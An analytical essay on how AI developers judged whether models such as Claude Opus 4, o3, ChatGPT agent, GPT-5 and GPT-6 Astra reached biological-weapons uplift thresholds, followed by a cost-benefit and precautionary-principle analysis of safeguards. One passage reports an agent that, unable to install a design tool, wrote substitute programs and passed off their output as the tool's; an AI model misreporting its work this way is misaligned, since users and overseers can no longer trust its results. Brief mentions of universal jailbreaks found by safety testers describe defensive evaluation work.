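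Sonnet 4 is the harder case because both of its virology scores fell between Anthropic's two thresholds. Anthropic writes that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold" of 80%, but only scores below 50% would have ruled the danger out. Sonnet 3.7 had been in the same position with 69.7% on an earlier virology test, and Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2 as well.

The case for clearing Sonnet 4 therefore rests mostly on the planning trial and the red-teaming. Another weakness of the trial is that participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the determination. That expectation looks reasonable because the Sonnet 4 group would have had to average 70% instead of 42% to reach the 2.8 line, and that gap is larger than the one between the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 groups.

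Any threshold will separate some pairs of similar models, so a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post was wrong to argue that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 should have been either both dangerous or both safe. Stein-Perlman makes a stronger objection, which is that Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4, as Anthropic repeatedly observes, and still be above the threshold, particularly if nobody knows how far above or below it Opus 4 is. He also complains that Anthropic does not explain which tests determined its decision, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed it.

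### What outside analysts concluded

Ho and Berg found that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because the tests do show that the danger is plausible, and under Anthropic's policy, being unable to rule it out is enough to activate the safeguards.

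Ho and Berg begin with the public benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests. As with other rule-out tests, a high score on these benchmarks is largely inconclusive. Ho and Berg give more weight to SecureBio's virology test than to LAB-Bench because the virology questions depend on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. For the private tests, including the planning trial, they conclude that outsiders can do little more than trust the companies. They accept that publishing a rubric might help an attacker, but doubt that this explains all the secrecy, since revealing the maximum possible score, for example, would be unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

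Ho and Berg also considered the main reasons to doubt the danger. Skilled laboratory work depends on physical technique that people learn by doing, and making a virus requires equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written tests measure little of either. But the two were unsure how much these obstacles protect the public, because virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other barriers, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

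Anthropic had a little evidence of its own on manual skill from a 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no sign that Claude helped with basic laboratory procedures. But the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement and suggested that inexperience may be less of a barrier than many had assumed. Much larger laboratory trials came later.

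Another critic thought Anthropic had done the best job of any company on these tests, but was more suspicious of its thresholds. The planning trial came closest to being able to rule the capability out, but Anthropic had not explained why it chose those thresholds or why a low score would exclude the most worrying scenarios. The critic thought the public information was consistent with Anthropic picking thresholds to get the outcome it wanted.

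That suspicion does not fit the record well for Opus 4. Anthropic published the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 with Sonnet 3.7, before it had any results for Opus 4, and then applied the more burdensome safeguards to Opus 4 even though it fell below the lower threshold. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared despite virology scores in the middle zone. Outsiders cannot test the suspicion either way without seeing how Anthropic derived the thresholds.

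The critic wanted companies to state their uncertainty in numbers and to have independent experts audit the decisions and publish their conclusions. Anthropic already shares its full assessment with outside testing partners, so an audit would not require it to publish sensitive details.

The same critic argued that several models without the stronger safeguards were plausibly above their own companies' thresholds, naming Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All three did better than expert virologists on SecureBio's test, and no public test ruled the capability out. The critic, who admitted to limited expertise in biology, personally estimated a chance of perhaps 35% that o3 was above the threshold, assuming that testers drew out the model's full abilities. By that estimate o3 was probably below the threshold, but a company that accepted a figure anywhere near 35% could hardly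 claim to have ruled the capability out. OpenAI had released o3 without its High safeguards.

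## OpenAI's decision and those that followed

On 18 June 2025, two months after releasing o3, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology, but gave no date. Its blog post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), still placed o3 below the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it.

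In the post, OpenAI conceded that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on o3, and it used the experience to improve its monitors and human review.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month later, on 17 July. It wrote in the system card that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and that the agent was a small improvement on them. OpenAI believed that several recent gains could together take a model over the threshold, even if each might look minor. This concern is reasonable, but it does not show that the agent crossed the threshold.

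### What the tests of the agent found

OpenAI's own question sets gave little reason to treat the agent differently from o3. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, a helpful-only version of the agent with web access scored no higher than earlier models. Every model compared beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI never treated as High.

The agent scored higher than any other model on 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, which was 42%. Another set of questions covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a laboratory. Every model scored above the 80th percentile of PhD holders (63%), but none scored above the 80% that experts' most common answers would earn.

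Web access can inflate such scores because a model may find the answers online. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol questions, just above the median scientist's score. It lowered the figure after removing more of this contamination.

Outside testers saw a clearer difference. Eight people from SecureBio tried the helpful-only agent and found it roughly equal to o3, except at finding and combining many sources. They gave it ten very hard biology questions that required thorough literature searches and usually defeated o3. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about one time in 20, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio chose questions that suited a model with good search tools. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed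 too.

Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and could combine background, experimental design and practical help in response to one request, which would give an attacker a clearer path to harm. But the agent was not reliable. In another SecureBio test, when it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's.

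OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and judged its answers close to a specialist's, though it did worse at carrying out tasks itself. They saw the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already have laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months. The experts' strongest evidence of uplift therefore concerned people more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's threshold, although they also worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

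OpenAI's staff differed in emphasis when describing the danger. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quoted Boaz Barak as saying that the risk is "very real" and that models now offer more than a web search does. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought that the agent could narrow the knowledge gap if it had no safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, kept to the official position that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence and had activated the safeguards anyway.

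### The novice study tested the safeguards

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices and found no clear benefit from the agent. The participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on, so the result does not show that the agent would be below the threshold without them. OpenAI reported the result as evidence that the safeguards worked.

The participants were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a biological threat. For one quiz they could use search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they could also use the agent.

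| Quiz topic | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | −3 to +15 points |
| A bacterium | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −13 to +11 points |

The ranges in the last column come from combining the confidence intervals that OpenAI published for each group. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that there was none. The figures support this conclusion, but the results of both quizzes are also consistent with a gain of 10 points.

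A trial relevant to the threshold would give novices the helpful-only agent, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in its planning trial. OpenAI reported no such trial for the agent.

### Why the agent and not o3

Several things could explain why OpenAI treated the agent as High but not o3, which had much the same scores.

SecureBio's results suggest that the agent's new tools made it more useful to an attacker. But OpenAI's experts found the agent weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions, and GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High three weeks later, performed about as well as o3.

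OpenAI may also have given more weight to outside opinion, since Barak cited the company's experts as well as its own tests. The experts' ratings support a precaution, but they are harder to use for comparing the agent with other models, because the experts made that comparison from general experience, not in a matched test.

A third possibility is that the safeguards were ready by July, whereas a High determination in April could have delayed o3 until they were finished. By July the company had spent more than a year on its biological safeguards, and outside testers had found serious weaknesses in them. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran four rounds of testing, starting with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The research organisation FAR.AI then spent 40 hours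 testing the agent and found three ways to partly bypass its safeguards, but judged it more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

Finally, OpenAI may have started to require less evidence. In June it wrote that o3 was below the threshold, and in July it wrote that its previous models had been on the cusp. Both statements can be true, so the change seems to be in how OpenAI treats a model close to the threshold.

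The readiness of the safeguards and a lower bar for applying them explain the most, because they also account for OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5. The evidence for both is circumstantial. They do not necessarily reflect badly on the July decision, since a precaution is easier to take once the safeguards exist. They reflect worse on the April decision, because if o3 was already close to the threshold, OpenAI released it with weaker protection than it later thought such a model should have.

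### GPT-5 and "organizational readiness"

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, repeats the "definitive evidence" wording for gpt-5-thinking, the system's reasoning model. OpenAI added that the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability, and said it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later, possibly more capable updates.

SecureBio's results show how little had changed since o3:

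| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% | not given |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| Very hard biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% | not given |

These are scores for the ordinary versions, which rarely refused the questions. SecureBio also questioned a helpful-only GPT-5 by hand and found it broadly similar to o3. OpenAI's new test, TroubleshootingBench, uses 52 unpublished protocols from working scientists, so that a model cannot look up the answers. GPT-5 beat o3 on it by one percentage point, but o3 still had the highest score on the tacit knowledge questions.

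OpenAI had defined High by a model's own abilities, but it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 mainly because of what a later version might be able to do. After August 2025, "treated as High" no longer implied that a model was more dangerous than one OpenAI had released as below High.

### From "no definitive evidence" to "precautionarily treated"

The precaution became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) listed all three models in that family as "High" in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

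OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The company thinks learning laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it uses four tests of troubleshooting and practical knowledge. The results below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
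| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faulty protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". The company added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

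The three passes are weaker than they look. OpenAI suspects that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated and may retire both. Astra also passes the tacit knowledge test only if refusals count as correct answers. It got 38 of the 60 questions right and declined to give full answers to another 16, so it would have needed to get at least 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%.

Counting refusals this way makes sense for estimating an upper limit on what the model can do, but the more thoroughly OpenAI trains a model to refuse, the higher that limit rises and the harder it becomes to rule the capability out. Testing a helpful-only version avoids this problem, and OpenAI used one when it tested Astra for the Critical threshold.

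Astra scored below the threshold on all four current Critical tests, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. It came closest when predicting whether altered virus shells will package properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls its thresholds for these tests preliminary, and it set several of them with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology.

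OpenAI's wording about High is inconsistent. In the overview of the same assessment, it wrote that it had "determined that Astra reaches" the High level in biology, which sounds like an affirmative finding. The detailed section gives only the precautionary conclusion, and it is the better guide because it contains the evidence. As of September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the phrase "no definitive evidence" without publishing a result to replace it.

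OpenAI was more definite about cybersecurity than about biology. Before Astra's release, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 3 September it had reached a firm conclusion, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra "meets our Critical threshold". One likely reason is that testers can safely let a model look for real software flaws on isolated computers, but they cannot safely let a novice make a real pathogen.

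In November OpenAI again classified both GPT-6.2 models as High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities, so it offers no new grounds for an affirmative finding. The testing was still useful for the safeguards, because it showed that an early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

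### Open weights leave no room for precaution

OpenAI could not take the same approach with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models it released on 5 August 2025 for anyone to download. Once someone has the weights, OpenAI cannot monitor the conversations, ban the user or prevent further training. It therefore had to make the case that the models were below High.

To make that case, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, and let it browse the web. The trained model still did worse than o3, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High. OpenAI also argued that other open models already performed nearly as well, so the release would add little danger.

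This is a stricter test than OpenAI applied to its closed models, because it covers what the model could do after an attacker modified it. But the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to judge o3 below High. Two days later, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5, whose biology results were about the same as o3's.

### Google DeepMind's alerts, and xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", which correspond to other companies' thresholds. To allow for uncertainty in its tests, Google sets a lower alert threshold for each level. An alert means that a model may reach the level before the next round of testing. Google then assesses how close the model is and prepares a response.

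In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources to cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google took extra measures against misuse as a precaution. An alert lets Google act on a worrying result without treating the model as having the dangerous capability. It also leaves Google more discretion, because the framework does not attach fixed safeguards to an alert.

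xAI, the company that makes Grok, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. A model card followed in August and described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. In SecureBio's tests Grok 4 was roughly level with o3 and GPT-5 on three sets of questions and behind them on the fourth. By the standard OpenAI used for GPT-5, it would have been a candidate for High safeguards too.

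Meta's 2025 framework uses a narrower test for its most serious tier. A model qualifies only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so one that only matched its rivals' capabilities would not.

The table lists the main determinations on novice-level thresholds.

| Company and model | Date | Claim | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not clearly rule out the threshold | ASL-3 |
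| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No "definitive evidence"; treated as High | High: refusal training, two-stage monitor, bans |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Reached the alert threshold | Precautionary measures against misuse |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Below High even after hostile training | Refusal training; no monitoring after download |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (reasoning model) | August 2025 | "On the cusp"; treated as High | High |
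| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 family | July 2026 | Treated as High | High |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "Precautionarily treated as High" | High |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Rated High | High |

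## When uncertainty is enough to justify safeguards

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that if the company is unsure whether it can rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". Buying a smoke detector without expecting a fire is a similar choice, and it makes sense because the detector is cheap, usually works and could prevent a disaster. A small chance of fire would not justify buying one that cost as much as the house. Whether doubt about an AI model justifies safeguards also depends on what they cost, how well they work and how much harm they might prevent.

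### How probable is too probable

Suppose a company is choosing between its ordinary protections and a stronger set of safeguards. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift.
- *L* is the expected loss if it does and the company adds no safeguards. It combines the chance that someone uses the model to carry out an attack with the harm the attack would do.
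- *r* is the share of that loss that the safeguards avert.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguards, including their cost to legitimate users.

Without the safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, society pays *C* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The safeguards are therefore worth having when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the lowest probability of danger that justifies them:

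*p\** = *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one in 1,000, and that the attack would do $1 trillion of harm, counting deaths as well as economic damage. *L* is then $1 billion a year. If the safeguards avert 80% of this and cost $40 million a year, *p\** is $40 million ÷ (0.8 × $1 billion), or 5%.

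| Illustrative case | Yearly cost | Share of loss averted | *p\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $40 million | 80% | 5% |
| Cost ten times higher | $400 million | 80% | 50% |
| Safeguards half as effective | $40 million | 40% | 10% |
| Both changes | $400 million | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the safeguards break even only if the model is certain to be dangerous. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the dangerous model would add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack instead of one in 1,000, *p\** in the starting case rises from 5% to 50%.

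One critic guessed that there was about a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 was above its threshold. That chance would therefore justify safeguards in the starting case, but not if they cost ten times as much.

A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is saying only that *p* is above some limit, which it usually doesn't state. If that limit is 1% and *p\** is 5%, the company will put safeguards on a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, even though their drawbacks outweigh their expected benefits. If the limit is 20% instead, the company will leave safeguards off a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even though the model should have them. "Cannot rule out" is therefore an incomplete reason for safeguards until someone states the limit, which should be *p\**.

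### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the evidence needed to accept a claim should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Richard Rudner argued that it should in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. He thought we should need much more confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk.

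For an AI company, the hypothesis is that its model is below the threshold. In the starting case, a company that wrongly rejects this hypothesis wastes $40 million on safeguards. A company that wrongly accepts it saves the $40 million but loses $800 million of protection, so it is $760 million worse off. Wrongly clearing a model is therefore 19 times as costly as wrongly protecting one, and the company should be at least 95% sure that the model is below the threshold before clearing it. This is the same as a *p\** of 5%.

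Jeffrey (1956) objected that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypothesis themselves. Rudner had already considered this idea and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Philosophers still dispute whether that reply works.

The dispute makes little difference to what a company should disclose. On either view, its testers should report *p*, and on Rudner's they should also explain the value judgement behind their standard of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI did neither in their 2025 determinations. Rudner worried that people who ignore these judgements still make them, but haphazardly. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain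 reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

Value judgements can also affect the test results themselves. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* illustrates this with research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts could not readily agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. Treating every borderline case as harmless will miss some cancers and make regulation too weak, while treating them all as cancer will raise false alarms and make it too strict. Researchers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless they use a better test, such as a larger study.

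Testers of AI models face similar choices. Anthropic counted the best result from several attempts on its virology tasks, and OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also included scores that counted refusals as correct answers. Both choices make a model look more capable. This helps estimate an upper limit, because a model that looks safe even on generous scoring probably is safe. But a company that uses the upper limit as its best estimate of *p* and compares it with a low *p\** counts the same caution twice. If *p\** is 5% and generous scoring raises the company's estimate from 4% to 8%, it will add safeguards that the original estimate did not justify.

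Small studies can also miss real risks. Douglas points out that a study with 50 rats at each dose could not detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in 100. A trial with nine novices has the same weakness. A company protecting a widely used model has to care if even one novice in 100 could succeed with the model's help, but at that rate there would be a 91% chance that all nine would fail.

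### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is a rule in environmental law for acting under uncertainty. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development, contains a weak version. It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

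*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) describes a strong version in almost the same words AI companies use. Under this version, anyone who "cannot rule out" a grave harm has a duty to take strong precautions against it.

The best-known criticism is *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003). Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle, which he considers close to a truism, because no sensible society demands certainty before it acts. He objects to the strong version. Precautions create risks too, so a rule against every possible serious harm forbids action, inaction and everything in between. For example, a filter that blocks help with a biological weapon might also delay a vaccine, and nobody can rule out that the delay would cause deaths. The strong version would therefore both require and forbid the filter. Sunstein thinks the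 principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

Requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the precautionary principle applies is not enough to stop it from giving contradictory instructions. Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the contradiction remains if the evidence that the precaution itself does harm also reaches the minimum.

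Stephen Gardiner's reply is to limit the cases in which the principle applies. He starts with maximin, a rule that picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule, as a simple example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option to avoid the 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions:

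- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Uncertainty appears to come close to justifying a narrow filter on a model like Claude Opus 4. A pandemic would be unacceptable, the test results make the danger at least credible, and most users would lose little. Reliable probabilities are also scarce, and Anthropic reports that its staff debate whether anyone can meaningfully estimate the risk.

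But a filter does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because an attacker might get around it. The worst outcome with the filter is a pandemic plus the cost of the filter, which is slightly worse than a pandemic alone, so maximin, applied strictly, recommends having no filter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a treatment with mild side effects might save a dying lake or do nothing. Maximin recommends leaving the lake untreated because the worst outcome of treatment is a dead lake plus the side effects.

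A different rule, minimax regret, does support treating the lake. Under this rule, a decision-maker works out how far each option could fall short of the best available choice, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The rule also supports a filter, because the filter's drawbacks are tiny compared with the harm of a pandemic it could have stopped. But minimax regret also ignores probability, so it would support halting a model's release to prevent an extremely unlikely catastrophe, provided the catastrophe was bad enough.

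Steel also criticises Gardiner's approach, but because its conditions describe easy cases, in which many decision rules agree, and so give little help when a precaution is costly or might fail. Steel's own answer to Sunstein is proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. Steel adds that cost comparisons should not make scientific uncertainty a reason for endless delay.

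This reply is more useful for AI safeguards because it requires a company to apply its own rule to them. If "we cannot rule out serious harm" is enough to restrict a model, the company also has to check whether the restriction could do serious harm. Applying the rule consistently does not determine how likely the danger has to be, so the company still needs something like *p\**.

Buchak keeps probabilities but gives worse outcomes extra weight. Reasonable people can differ on how much, but Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. One of Buchak's example weightings counts a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe as about two in 1,000, which roughly halves *p\** in the starting case, from 5% to 2.5%. A cautious society should therefore add safeguards sooner, but it should still consider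 their cost.

### Is the loss large enough?

The case for safeguards starts from the size of the possible harm. Kaplan told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do, other than a biological attack, might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions.

A sceptic can reply that *L* depends on a long chain of events. Someone has to want to cause a pandemic, choose to use the model, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the pathogen. If each step is unlikely, *L* could be small even for a model above the threshold. Anthropic itself puts AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Sunstein warns about probability neglect, the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is.

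An unlikely harm can still matter if it is large enough, though. Sunstein also writes that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. That is one expected death, so a similar chance of a pandemic that killed millions would be far more serious.

Uncertainty about *L* is not a reason to assume it is small. Gardiner (2004) made this point about climate change, where the uncertainties "cut both ways" because the damage could be much worse or much milder than expected. Suppose *L* is equally likely to be $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion a year. The average is then $3.7 billion, which lowers *p\** in the starting case from 5% to about 1.4%. This uncertainty strengthens the case for safeguards because the high value raises the average much more than the low value reduces it.

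This reasoning is easy to abuse. Anyone can make *L* enormous by assigning a small probability to an even worse disaster, and almost any precaution then looks worthwhile. The highest figure therefore needs some evidence, which is why Gardiner insists on realistic outcomes. Anthropic has not published the modelling behind its view of the risk. Of the four quantities, *L* is the hardest for outsiders to check and could most easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

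Incentives are also a problem because the company bears much of *C*, in staff time and lost customers, while the public bears nearly all of *L*. A company that considered only its own losses would set *p\** far too high.

### Do the safeguards work?

Kaplan does not claim that Anthropic's protections are perfect, and he accepts that one attacker who got through could do enormous harm. Safeguards can be worth having even if they fail fairly often, though this risk would be a strong objection if Anthropic claimed that its safeguards made a dangerous model safe. In the starting case, safeguards that avert only 40% of the loss are justified when *p* is above 10%. If the model is certainly dangerous, safeguards are justified as long as they avert more than 4% of the loss.

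Working out *r* from a filter's accuracy is hard. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a difficult test set. If it had the same independent chance of catching each dangerous answer, an attacker who needed three answers would get all three only about 0.4% of the time. But a universal jailbreak works on one question after another, so the filter's failures are not independent. An attacker who has one may get every answer, while an attacker without one gets very little.

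*r* therefore depends heavily on how many attackers can find or borrow a working jailbreak, and how long the company takes to notice and fix it. When Perrigo wrote about the Opus 4 release, Anthropic's bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had fixed, and the researcher had been paid $25,000. OpenAI also fixed the universal jailbreaks that UK government testers found. These discoveries show that the safeguards can fail and that testers can find weaknesses before attackers use them.

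The novice threshold helps the safeguards a little, because someone who needs a model's help with basic laboratory work will probably have to ask many questions. Perrigo reports that Anthropic's classifiers specifically target these long chains. But a novice in biology may be good at getting around filters, or may copy a method from someone who is.

### Are the costs small and reversible?

Anthropic tried to limit the burden on ordinary users by making its filters narrow. According to Kaplan, it aimed to block help only with the worst biological weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic, rather than with every biological weapon that could kill people. This gives up some protection, but it is a sensible trade if pandemics account for most of *L*.

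The main objection is that even narrow filters obstruct some legitimate research, which can harm people's health as well as cause inconvenience. A company that counts only its own spending will underestimate *C*. If the filters delay work on treatments, the calculation should include both the lost benefits and the lives the filters might save.

Supporters can reply that an unnecessary safeguard is a much less serious mistake than a missing one, because a company can remove a filter but nobody can undo a pandemic. Kaplan said that Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model did not need the stricter standard.

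But the company has to be willing to remove the safeguards when the evidence changes. Suppose *p* is 10% in the starting case. The safeguards avert an expected $80 million of harm in the first year and cost $40 million. The net gain of $40 million justifies adding them. If better evidence then lowers *p* to 1%, they avert an expected $8 million a year, for a net loss of $32 million a year. If the company keeps them for two more years, the losses exceed the first year's gain.

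### What if other models have no safeguards?

Safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. For example, OpenAI added its High safeguards to GPT-5 after it had released o3 without the full set, and the two models had similar biology scores.

Suppose 90% of the attackers whom a company's safeguards would have stopped can get the same help elsewhere. In the starting case, the share of the loss averted falls from 80% to 8%, and *p\** rises from 5% to 50%. The objection is therefore strong when the other model is as useful and as easy to obtain. It is weaker when the company's model is clearly ahead of its rivals, and also because some attackers will not know which alternative is best. Its strength can also change after release, because a rival may catch up or add safeguards.

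Another reply is that one company's safeguards may encourage others to add them. Anthropic told Perrigo that its policy had created a "race to the top" in safety. In a hypothetical case, two companies have equally capable models, *p* is 20%, and safeguards cost each company $40 million a year. If only one company adds them, most attackers use the other model, and the safeguards avert $16 million of expected harm. If the other company follows, the total rises to $160 million. The first company's safeguards alone cost more than the harm they avert, but they make it worthwhile for the other company to add its own.

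With these numbers, the first company's safeguards are worth the money if they raise the chance that its rival acts by about a quarter, so the company does not need to be confident that the rival will follow. It is unclear whether safeguards have this effect in practice. OpenAI activated its High safeguards soon after Anthropic activated ASL-3, but it had begun work on them much earlier, so it may well have activated them without Anthropic's example.

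If every company waits for the others to adopt safeguards, none will, even though everyone would be better off if they all did. Rival models without safeguards are therefore a better argument for a common standard than for giving up on safeguards.

### A filter, a block and a halt

The same uncertainty can justify one precaution but not another. The table compares three possible responses to a model, again with *L* at $1 billion a year and invented figures for costs and effectiveness.

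| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of loss averted | *p\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter on weapons-related help | $40 million | 80% | 5% |
| Block on all biology | $600 million | 90% | 67% |
| Halt to release | $5 billion | 100% | Above 100%, so never justified |

A block on all biology stops students from learning about cells and doctors from asking about infections, so it costs far more than a narrow filter and adds only a little protection. If the model had an 80% chance of being dangerous, the block would be better than doing nothing but worse than the narrow filter, because it would avert $80 million more in expected harm than the filter and cost $560 million more. A company should therefore compare a broad precaution with the best narrow one, as Steel's efficiency requirement implies.

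Blocking biological help for everyone could also slow the response to a natural outbreak, so a company that restricts whatever it cannot prove harmless would, by its own rule, have to restrict the block. A narrow filter is easier to defend because it is much harder to describe a realistic way it could cause a disaster.

A halt makes sense only if the stakes are much higher or weaker measures fail. If *L* were $100 billion a year instead of $1 billion, a halt would beat doing nothing whenever *p* was above 5%. It would beat the narrow filter only if *p* was above about 25%, because the filter already averts most of the loss at a small fraction of the cost. A filter cannot work for open-weight models, for example, so withholding the weights may be the only effective precaution.

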